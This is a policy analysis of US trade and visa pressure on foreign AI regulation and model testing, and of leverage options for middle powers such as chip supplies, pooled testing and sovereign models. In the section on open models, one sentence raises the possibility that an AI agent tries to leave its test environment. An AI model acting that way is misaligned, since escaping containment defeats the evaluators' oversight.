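A foreign threat to fine or exclude a developer works only if the government is willing to carry it out. The US government can discourage it from doing so by threatening tariffs, refusing visas or suspending agreements. In the earlier calculation, such pressure on the EU or Canada lowers *r*, the chance that the foreign penalty is imposed.

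Most of this pressure has so far concerned digital taxes, competition law and online content, but Washington could use the same tools against a law that required testing of AI models.

### The policy of February 2025

Vice President JD Vance described the new approach at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* reports his complaint that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he said America "cannot and will not accept".

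Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum instructing his trade officials to act on the complaint. Under *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (Federal Register, 2025), the United States will respond with tariffs and other measures when a foreign fine, tax or regulation is "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer" significant funds or intellectual property away from American companies. Because any one of these criteria is enough, a rule that treats every company alike could still count as disproportionate.

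Two of the memorandum's criteria could easily fit a testing law, although it doesn't mention AI models or safety institutes. Officials must consider foreign regulations that could inhibit the "intended operation" of American companies, which might include a compulsory month of testing before a launch. They must also consider anything that could require a company to jeopardise its intellectual property, and a developer could argue that a demand for its model's weights does this.

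The memorandum also directed the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to set up a way for companies to report foreign rules that harm them. A developer unhappy with a request from an EU regulator can therefore ask the US government to object, though this might damage the developer's relations with the regulator.

### Letters, visas and a list of European companies

In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had sent the European Commission and several European governments a letter opposing the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The code was already running late, and the Commission published it on 10 July with its commitment to outside evaluation intact. American companies then split over whether to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

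The US government also put pressure on individuals. On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor Americans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hatred or disinformation.

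None of the five was involved in testing AI models. But a visa ban is easy for Washington to impose and could hamper testers, who sometimes have to travel to California. Commission officials went there in May 2026 to ask Anthropic about Mythos. There is no public sign that the US government has refused a visa to a foreign safety institute's staff.

That same December, USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept its digital rules. The possible targets it named included the German software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral has more to lose than most because it is the closest thing the EU has to its own alternative to the American developers.

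### How a tariff threat works now

In 2025 Trump could use an economic emergency law to impose a tariff within days of announcing it on social media. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law didn't allow such tariffs. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs after an investigation into a foreign country's practices. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, announced a series of these investigations on 20 February. RegFollower reports that the subjects he listed included discrimination against American technology firms.

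Greer tried talking first. In April he said that the US government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. The Korea Times (2026) reported that he told Congress the same month that he wanted to see "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU.

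By summer the threats had grown louder:

- In June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning new digital services taxes, as reported in Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.
- On 21 July Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reported that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 investigation of the EU's two main platform laws.
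- On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers.
- On 24 July Trump said that such an investigation would begin "immediately", that the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" and that he expected a substantial tariff, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

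By mid-August USTR had not formally opened the investigation, though it said it expected to do so soon, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek site Insider.gr. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, described the Commission's response as buying time through dialogue. Delay helps the EU more than it did in 2025, because a Section 301 case takes months and companies can challenge the result in court.

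The tariffs that moved forward in the autumn concerned manufacturing. On 25 November USTR found that 14 economies produced more manufactured goods than a free market would support. The proposed rates, listed in National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, are up to 15 per cent for the EU, Japan and South Korea. USTR could raise them to 20 per cent for the EU and Japan, and 25 per cent for South Korea, if it judges their existing commitments unsatisfactory. Britain and Canada were not among the economies investigated.

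Washington could use the higher tariff rates to enforce the promises about digital rules that the EU and South Korea made in their trade deals. USTR hasn't said it would do so. The European Commission says the 15 per cent ceiling in its 2025 deal must hold whatever the investigation finds, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas "toma nota" de nuevos aranceles de EE.UU* (2026).

Such a threat might make European officials hesitate, as a rough calculation shows. The EU sells the United States about €500 billion of goods a year, so five extra percentage points of tariff on all of it would come to €25 billion a year, about 40 times the €600 million maximum fine on the hypothetical developer in the previous section. European exporters would lose sales, but American importers would pay the duty and pass on some of the cost, and product exemptions would reduce the total. Even if the harm to Europe were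 only a tenth of the duty, it would be about four times the fine.

American tariffs would also hurt different people from those who benefit from AI rules. A German carmaker gains very little when the AI Office tests a language model, but it could lose customers if the test provoked a tariff, and it would complain to its government.

Europe can retaliate too. The EU may suspend its own tariff cuts if Washington breaks the 2025 deal, according to HuffPost Greece. It also has counter-tariffs ready, but the Commission extended the hold on them in the summer of 2026, according to EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026).

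### What trade agreements say about digital rules

In their joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies want to charge services such as YouTube for carrying their traffic. It made no promise to change the AI Act. In *Trump droht der EU mit weiteren Zöllen*, Bade describes digital regulation as a question the deal left unresolved, which helps to explain why the two sides were fighting about it again a year later.

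Older agreements may restrict a testing law more directly. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars its members from demanding access to the source code of another member's software as a condition of selling it. The US–Japan digital trade agreement has a similar article. Both make an exception for a regulator that needs the code for a specific investigation or examination.

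Canada or Japan could probably require a developer to let testers send prompts to a model, because prompts don't reveal source code. A law that made every developer hand over its code before launch would be much harder to defend. It is unclear whether weights count as source code, since nobody writes them as code. American negotiators agreed to both texts before anyone was arguing about access to language models.

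The United States can also withdraw cooperation it has promised. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the American and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It included further work between UK AISI and the US centre. Washington suspended the deal in December. According to press reports, the reason was slow progress in wider trade talks, in which American officials wanted changes to Britain's food standards and digital services tax.

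The suspension showed that Washington was prepared to risk technical cooperation in a dispute over tax and food. Model testing evidently continued, though, since UK AISI examined Mythos Preview four months later.

### What did the five governments concede?

The last column of the table is a judgement about causes, based on the timing, the governments' stated reasons and whether they had other motives.

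| Government | What it did | How well American pressure explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Withdrew its digital services tax in June 2025 | Very well |
| South Korea | Promised in November 2025 not to discriminate against American companies in digital rules | Very well |
| Britain | Declined to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025 | Unclear |
| Britain | Repeatedly delayed its AI bill | Partly |
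| EU | Postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Partly |
| Japan | Passed an AI law without penalties in May 2025 | Poorly |

#### Canada

Canada's digital services tax was set at 3 per cent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later the Canadian finance department said it would withdraw the tax to support the negotiations.

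The concession brought Canada little. The talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent, and in October he broke off the talks again over a television advertisement.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed because of domestic politics, not American pressure. It died on 6 January 2025, before Trump took office, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament during a crisis in his own party. Canada still has no AI law, and American pressure may have discouraged the government from trying again.

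#### South Korea

South Korea's promise appears in a joint fact sheet that the two governments published on 14 November 2025, alongside the terms of their tariff deal. Under the promise, American companies should not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers from laws on network usage fees and online platforms. Greer was still asking South Korea for "outcomes" five months later, so he evidently didn't think the promise was enough.

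The fact sheet did not stop South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The law sets requirements for the most powerful models and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. South Korean companies had also asked for leniency, and lawmakers had settled the size of the fine in December 2024. A fine that small would hardly influence an American developer, even without Washington's objections.

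#### Britain

Britain and the United States were the most prominent countries to refuse to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. The EU and about 60 other countries signed, including Canada, Japan and South Korea. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal seriously enough with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

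Britain's official reason for refusing is plausible, because it had built its own AI policy around security risks and renamed its AI institute to match three days later. But refusing also caused the government no trouble at home and pleased an administration it was trying to win over. Either motive would have led to the same decision, so the refusal isn't evidence for one over the other.

The evidence about Britain's AI bill is better. In 2024 the Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June the government was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, over which it was losing votes in the House of Lords. Copyright explains why the bill grew and took longer, but not why ministers had already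 delayed it by February.

Britain has resisted on some points. It kept its digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. In October 2026, shortly after the dispute over UK AISI's access, ministers were using the cyber security bill to seek the power to inspect foreign AI companies.

#### The European Union

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke, the European Commission adopted a work programme that withdrew a proposal to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The speech can't have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission spends weeks preparing a work programme. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because member states and the parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Officials may also have expected American objections, but the proposal had been stuck for years.

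It is harder to judge how far American pressure delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover AI systems for purposes such as hiring staff or assessing loans. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, after American officials and companies had complained about the Act for months. But in July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, so the Commission would have had a serious practical problem under any American president.

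The postponement left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which are the ones that matter for testing. The best evidence that American pressure has limits is that the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on schedule, nine days after Trump promised to investigate the EU, and officials used it within the month.

Pressure may still affect how firmly the Commission uses its powers. In September 2026, Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* summarised a Financial Times report that tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of cases against American companies for 18 months. An unnamed European official said the EU avoided needless provocations in technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure kept it from opening investigations.

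The size of the fines is ambiguous evidence. Penalties under the Digital Markets Act totalled €1.6 billion up to August 2026, much less than the €4.1 billion that Google owes in a single older case, according to a Politico report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. A representative of European companies that compete with Google saw this as a loss of nerve. Alexandre de Streel, an academic at a Brussels think tank, replied that the law aims to change behaviour and that fines are a poor measure of its success. In July the Commission had also ordered Google, without imposing a fine, to share search data with competitors and open its Android phone software to rival AI assistants.

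Similarly, American threats may not explain the Commission's caution on AI. It has gone no further than requesting documents so far, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with Washington, but the Act's procedure and the AI Office's shortage of testers would probably have made it just as cautious anyway.

The EU has not abandoned digital taxes either. The Commission first proposed an EU-wide levy in 2018, then put it aside for international negotiations. In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU leaders, proposed reviving talks on such a levy to help pay for the next budget. It would cover companies with a worldwide turnover above €750 million, at least €50 million of it in Europe. The State Department said within days that it opposed the idea, according to a Politico report summarised by the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

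#### Japan

Japan's AI law relies on companies to cooperate with the government and has no fines. An expert group advising the government had recommended a light approach in a draft report in December 2024, before Trump took office. Japan had long preferred guidelines for AI, partly because it wanted more companies to adopt the technology. The law may therefore not have been a response to Vance's speech, even though it looks like what he was asking for and the Japanese parliament passed it only three months later.

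Japan has been firmer on smartphone software than on AI. Its competition law for smartphone software took full effect in December 2025, although the companies it covers, Apple and Google, are both American. Fines can reach 20 per cent of the relevant sales in Japan. If Japan were simply doing as Washington wished, it would have been more likely to drop this law than to avoid a strict AI law it had never planned.

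The clearest American successes therefore involved a tax and a promise about platforms. No government is known to have given up a power to test AI models because of American pressure, but only the EU had such a power. Threats can also discourage governments from proposing laws, which would leave very little evidence.

### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

The American argument is that some European rules work as trade barriers even though they don't mention nationality. Five of the seven companies that the EU calls "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act are American (Romano, 2026), or six if one counts Booking by its parent company in Connecticut. ITIF (2026) calls the law's thresholds "reverse-engineered", meaning that lawmakers chose the numbers to catch particular companies. If so, European rivals benefit from restrictions they don't have to obey.

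The Commission replies that the law applies equally to every company that meets the criteria, whatever its country of origin, according to Money.ro's *Trump amenință UE și vrea șterse amenzile aplicate giganților din tehnologie*. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is also a gatekeeper. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, defended the Google fine on behalf of consumers. In KIRO 7's *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, she says products should succeed because they are better, not because the search engine's owner also owns them.

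Most of the largest platforms are American, so any rule for the largest platforms will mostly affect American companies, and counting nationalities can't settle whether ITIF's suspicion is right. The Digital Markets Act looks mainly at companies with at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in Europe or a market value of €75 billion. A better test is to check which companies a slightly lower threshold would have covered. If it would have added several European platforms, ITIF's suspicion would be reasonable. If it would have added almost no other companies, the thresholds probably just identify very large platforms.

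The AI Act does fairly well on this test. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's law sets its threshold ten times higher, so the European law reaches smaller developers. Epoch AI has estimated that Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would put it under the stricter European duties but not the Californian ones. The Commission's first requests under the Act also went to Chinese companies. California regulates many of the same developers for similar reasons, so it is hard to argue that only hostility to America could explain such rules.

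The complaint about intellectual property may be harder to answer. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer describes the orders about Google's search data and Android as "a de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft". He could say the same if the AI Office demanded a model's weights. One important difference is that Google has to give its data to competitors, while a developer would show its model to officials who must keep it confidential. An American official might reply that this difference would disappear if the model leaked.

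Even if the EU won the argument about discrimination, it could still face a tariff. Section 301 covers practices that are "unreasonable or discriminatory", and USTR decides for itself what is unreasonable. In its November findings on manufacturing, USTR (2026) called the policies of all 14 economies unreasonable, and that was enough to propose tariffs on them all.

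## Could chips, pooled testing or home-built models give other countries more leverage?

American AI developers depend on other countries too. Their chips are made using Dutch machines, South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals, and the developers want more places to build data centres. Other governments could bargain with these supplies and sites, pool their testing so that a developer deals with one team instead of five, or build their own models so that they need American ones less.

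The value of each plan depends on what a country could withhold or offer, how soon that would have an effect, what the country itself would lose, and how the US government could respond.

### Who supplies what?

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of those machines, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints* by Dylan, who used to lead policy work at UK AISI.

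High-bandwidth memory sits close to the processor in an AI chip. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* explains that a chip with more memory can hold more of a model without splitting it across several chips. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints. Three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate its supply, according to the think tank ORF Middle East.

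The shares for memory and photoresist in the table are rough industry estimates, and the last two columns are inferences.

| Supply | Who controls it | How soon a cut would hurt | How Washington could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Slowly, because chipmakers keep the machines they have | Restrict the American parts and technology inside the machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, about four-fifths in 2025 | Within months, because every new AI chip needs it | Support the American maker, Micron, and restrict equipment for Korean factories in China |
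| Photoresist | Japanese companies, about nine-tenths | Within months, because it doesn't keep for long | Tariffs, and help for new suppliers |
| Sites and power for data centres | Many countries, none dominant | Over years | Build elsewhere, or withhold the chips |

The Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge (2026) argues that positions like these can give a country far more leverage than its diplomatic weight suggests. It describes ASML's machines as a possible "weapon" for cutting a country off from advanced chips.

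### Why is a threat to stop supplies hard to believe?

The best evidence comes from a dispute between 2022 and 2024, when the US government wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML selling some of its less advanced machines to China. Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both governments about the talks.

The Dutch seemed at first to have some leverage. Washington restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, partly to win Dutch support. The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Dutch did not impose controls until June, and they then licensed ASML to keep shipping machines to China. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 to 29 per cent in 2023.

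But Dylan found that the two governments had agreed the slow timetable in advance. The Dutch revoked some of the licences after American officials complained. None of the former American officials mentioned Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They had mainly wanted to stay on good terms with an ally, and many later thought they should have pushed harder.

The US government could have pushed harder by using the foreign direct product rule, which one official called a "pistol on the table". The rule extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. ASML makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy and gets their light source from its subsidiary in San Diego.

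Former American officials may play down how much the Dutch worried them. The Dutch were also resisting a demand, which they could do by carrying on as before. A government seeking access to a model would probably have a harder task, because it would be the one making the demand.

Dylan concludes that an asset gives a country leverage only if others can't replace it, losing it would hurt the leading power more than withholding it would hurt the country, and the country can endure retaliation for long enough. ASML meets only the first condition. It makes about 70 EUV machines a year. If each sells for roughly €200 million, a year's embargo would cost it about €14 billion in sales, and many of the first companies hurt would be chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. Few Dutch politicians would accept those losses to get a safety institute a month's access to an unreleased model.

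South Korea could make a quicker threat by withholding memory chips, but its economy depends heavily on chip exports, and it relies on American troops for protection against North Korea. Japan also depends on American protection. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but says that using it to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal".

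Withholding supplies also encourages customers to replace them. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. South Korean chipmakers kept producing, and their government paid to develop other sources. Japan eased the controls in 2023, after relations had improved for other reasons.

China shows that a supply threat can work when a country meets all of Dylan's conditions. In April and October 2025, it extended its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The October rules covered foreign products containing traces of Chinese material, according to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*. Within weeks, Washington agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend one of its export rules, and China suspended the October controls. But China doesn't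 depend on the United States for its defence, and it was prepared to lose trade.

### Why might a linked deal be easier?

An offer is more credible than a threat that would harm the government making it. In return for access to American models, South Korea could offer more memory chips, or the Netherlands and Japan could promise to keep their best chipmaking equipment away from China. If Washington refused, the supplier would sell to other customers instead.

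After the June shutdown, Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, said that South Korea should use its strength in chips to become a "trusted partner" and keep its access to American models (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). He also expects Washington to demand very strict cybersecurity from any country it trusts.

Data centres may be the easiest thing to offer because developers want computing power quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that doubling the price of electricity would cost an American data centre less than a one-year delay would. Losing the usual state tax breaks would cost about 60 per cent as much as the delay. A country with expensive power could still attract a developer if it issued permits and connected the site to the grid sooner than an American state would.

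Leicht explained how such a deal could work in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A country would offer perhaps a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years, when a large site normally takes 18 to 24 months. In return, the developer would promise to release its models there on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington later tried to restrict exports, the developer would risk breaking its contract and losing the computers, so it would lobby for an exemption. In the earlier calculation, this would lower *q*, the chance that Washington punishes the developer for giving access.

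He knew of no deal that included such a promise, and the early data-centre projects are not encouraging. OpenAI pulled back from part of its Norwegian project, leaving Microsoft to take over. It also withdrew from its British one, citing copyright law and energy prices. A government that had already paid for roads and power lines would be in a weak position if the developer lost interest.

The promise of equal access to products on sale also wouldn't give a safety institute access to restricted models. It would not have given Britain Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, because that model wasn't on general sale. Leicht thinks access to restricted models would depend mostly on shared security standards, with the data centre as an extra incentive. A government could also ask for a testing clause, such as a month with each new model before the developer runs it in the local data centre, but the developer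 could still launch the model elsewhere first.

Chatham House describes a fuller bargain, in which a country commits entirely to one superpower's AI ecosystem in exchange for guaranteed access and lower costs. This would please Washington, but the country would have less leverage afterwards because it would have given up the option of buying elsewhere.

### One test for several governments

Pooled testing would make it cheaper for the developer to agree to tests. Using the earlier invented figures, five separate tests would cost the company $10 million and bring it $9 million in benefits ($5 million from the first and $1 million from each of the others).

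Suppose the five governments instead sent one team, with British hacking experts, Korean and Japanese speakers, and officials who knew what the EU's rules required. The test might be worth $7 million to the company and, because a larger team needs more support, cost it $3 million. The company would gain $4 million, compared with $3 million from the single best tester. The risk of a leak would also fall. It was nearly 6 per cent for six separate tests in the earlier example, and would be about 2 per cent for one American test and one joint foreign test.

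Pooling can also make refusal more expensive. If an American objection costs the company $10 million on average, as in the earlier table, the joint test would leave it $6 million worse off. But suppose the five governments agreed to respond to a refusal by delaying the company's new models together, with a 10 per cent chance of causing it a $100 million loss. Refusing would then cost it an average of $10 million, and it would again be $4 million better off consenting. At the same odds, a single government that could cause only a $20 million loss would add $2 million to the average cost of refusing.

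A joint test would have its own weaknesses. The institute hosting it would need security that every member and developer trusted, and Washington could shut out all five governments by blocking one test. If the five had relied on a joint test in London this September, the reported White House request would have affected them all. But Washington would then have been refusing five allies at once, which might have made it more reluctant to make the request.

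### The international network of institutes

The governments could develop such a test through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Schwab et al.), to which their institutes already belong. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

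The US government hosted that meeting and was the network's first chair. Britain took over as coordinator when the network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. It is unclear from public accounts how active the US centre has been since then.

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A later exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Swahili. The institutes learned how much small differences in method, such as translation and scoring, can change a result.

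All three models had open weights, so the network could download them without asking the developers for early access. The exercises show that institutes from many countries can run one test together, but they don't show that a developer would let them test an unreleased model. The British and American tests of unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2024 are a closer precedent, but only two governments took part, and one of them was the developers' own.

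American participation would make a joint test much safer for developers, because Washington would be unlikely to punish a company for taking part in a test that the US government had helped to run. It would also give Washington a say over which models the other countries saw. A network without the United States could choose which models to test, but it would have no protection if Washington objected.

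In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes developing the network into an international agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Countries without an approved system of regulation would lose the right to import the best AI chips, which would give them a reason to join. He points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item.

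That incentive would work on most governments but not on the US government, which controls much of the chip technology itself. Belfield wrote when the US was still promoting international testing, and he says his plan would take years or decades.

A smaller agreement might interest the companies. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis urged a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in June, covering AI rules, chips, model access and safety risks. Developers have an obvious reason to like one set of rules. But if Washington led the coalition, the other members would depend on its approval for access, much as they do now.

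### What Britain and Canada agreed

Britain and Canada took a modest step towards pooled testing on 13 October 2026, the day after Britain announced that its early access would continue. They renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. Under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments will:

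- work on compatible security standards that each can recognise
- share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports
- hold regular exchanges on what the newest models can do and how to evaluate them
- explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities"

Canada has more to gain from this immediately, because UK AISI has early access to unreleased models and the Canadian AI Safety Institute is not known to. A Canadian on loan to UK AISI could learn from its tests of those models. But a developer that shares a model with Britain in confidence may not let Britain share the results with Canada, and the statement doesn't cover how the two governments would handle this.

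The statement uses the verb "explore", which commits neither country to a joint test, and it doesn't mention unreleased models or a common response if a developer refuses access. The partnership may therefore save a developer work if the two institutes coordinate their requests, but it adds no penalty for refusing. It would also be hard to copy with Japan, South Korea and the EU because they are outside the Five Eyes.

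Solomon, Canada's AI minister, seems to want a larger group. He convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety on 18 September. Three days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier AI models.

### Models built at home

A government with a good model of its own would lose less if an American developer shut it out. Suppose an American model would find 100 flaws in a bank's software and a domestic one would find 60 of them. Losing the American model would leave 40 of those flaws undiscovered, compared with all 100 if the country had no model of its own. The government could threaten to restrict the American developer with less fear of harming its own banks.

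South Korea is trying to build such a fallback. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a plan in July for a cybersecurity model by the end of 2026. Developers would train existing South Korean models further on security data. This is far quicker than building a new model, but the result will have the same limits as the models it starts from. Analysts told Park that South Korea still lagged in software, computing capacity and large-scale training. Lim also thinks domestic models will struggle to replace the world's leading models, though the project could strengthen the country's AI industry.

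During the June shutdown, the Tokyo company Sakana AI took another approach with Fugu, a product that coordinates several existing models. Fugu is said to match Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks, although Sakana hasn't trained a frontier model itself, according to Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Combining models can improve results because one model can check another's work or take over the tasks it does best. But matching benchmark scores doesn't show that Fugu could find software flaws as well as Mythos 5. If Fugu relies on American models, another export order could weaken it.

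Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, publishes the weights of many of its models. It has American customers, so it has evidently built something useful. But Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that neither Mistral nor Canada's Cohere has come close to the frontier, and that a serious attempt to reach it would need a new organisation funded by several governments.

He estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. He admits that he isn't an expert on data centres and that the figures could be far off. Still, his estimate works out to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $700 billion or more that Brookings says five American technology companies expect to invest in 2026. Brookings thinks that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending, and that scattered national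 projects costing a few billion dollars will hardly change the balance.

Even with funding, the project would still depend on the US government. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that it would need American chips and that its engineers would at first want American coding agents. The US government could restrict both, or raise tariffs and reduce intelligence sharing until some members left. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because each may prefer its own deal with Washington.

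The US government can offer them an alternative that concedes less. According to Lawfare, American officials promote packages that would let other countries build "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". A country could control how it used such a system, but it would still depend on American suppliers. This could satisfy a ministry that wants to keep its data at home, but it would not give a safety institute early access to the next American model.

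### What can an open model show?

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without permission. A safety institute gets full white-box access that the developer can't withdraw. Open-weight models are therefore good for training staff and developing new tests, and they show what criminals can already run themselves.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2024, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. Both estimates compare published results, so they exclude closed models that a company hasn't released. Open developers may also choose training data that raises benchmark scores more than it improves practical work. Even a three-month lag is significant, because a developer can replace its leading model in less time than that.

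Testing even an equally capable open model would be a poor substitute for testing a particular American one. Two models with the same overall score can have different weaknesses, because their developers used different data and training methods. One may be able to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, while the other's developer removed that material from its training data. Testing the open model also can't show whether Anthropic's filters stop a hacker, or whether OpenAI's latest agent tries to leave its test environment. A home-built model has the same limits. It can reduce a country's need for American models, but the country's citizens will still be exposed to attacks that use those models.

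Leicht doubts that Washington would welcome an allied project to build open models just behind the frontier. Each dangerous ability would reach everyone, including terrorists, within months of its American release, and American companies would have only those months to sell it before the project matched it. If developers stopped releasing their best models, the project would also have fewer results to imitate and might fall further behind.

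### Should middle powers try to constrain American developers?

Leicht, who has written about AI middle powers since early 2025, now argues that they should stop using domestic law to influence how American companies develop their models. He thinks the AI Act can impose some paperwork, but that developers will ask the US administration to resist any rule as soon as it becomes burdensome. He considers the EU's code of practice an effective tool for the Act's safety rules, but doubts that it adds much to California's law.

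He also thinks these efforts are counterproductive. American safety advocates have to answer accusations that they are importing European rules, which makes it harder to win support at home. Politicians in Europe and Asia distrust advisers who want to use their country's scarce leverage to benefit the whole world. Leicht would rather see middle powers defend themselves against AI-assisted crime and prepare their economies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to good use.

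Events in 2026 partly support this case. The EU has used its new powers only to request documents, and no one has tested whether it would insist on something a developer found painful. But avoiding regulation didn't protect other countries. Britain had no AI law when it lost early access to Mythos 5.1, and the June order treated Canada and Japan the same as the EU. Leicht's objection is also strongest against rules that change how companies build models. A request to test a finished model is less demanding, although a compulsory month of testing could still delay its release.

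Schwab and colleagues reply that published research can't yet settle the argument, because most surveys list countries' laws without recording what duties they impose or on whom. They agree that middle powers acting alone can't write treaties that bind frontier developers. But these countries could set up the practical systems that a later treaty would need, and close gaps in their own laws before there is an international agreement.

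guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, answers Leicht on the question of power. The essay accepts that ASML alone gave the Netherlands almost no leverage, but proposes combining it with Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy in one negotiation for access. No one has seriously tried this, and it would cost far less than a $500 billion model. If it failed, the members could use the same alliance to build one.

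The difficulty is keeping the members together. If five governments each had an independent 80 per cent chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that all five would hold out would be only about 33 per cent. guywj acknowledges that Washington could pressure members into leaving one by one, but notes that it could do the same to Leicht's joint project.

Forethought goes further and suggests that middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington denies them frontier AI. Sales to China would replace some of the exports they would lose, which addresses one reason why their threat to withhold exports isn't credible. But Washington would probably retaliate harder over sales to China than over almost anything else these countries could do. Forethought admits that the idea is far outside mainstream politics and recommends milder steps too, such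 as hosting data centres and investing in AI companies in return for guaranteed access.

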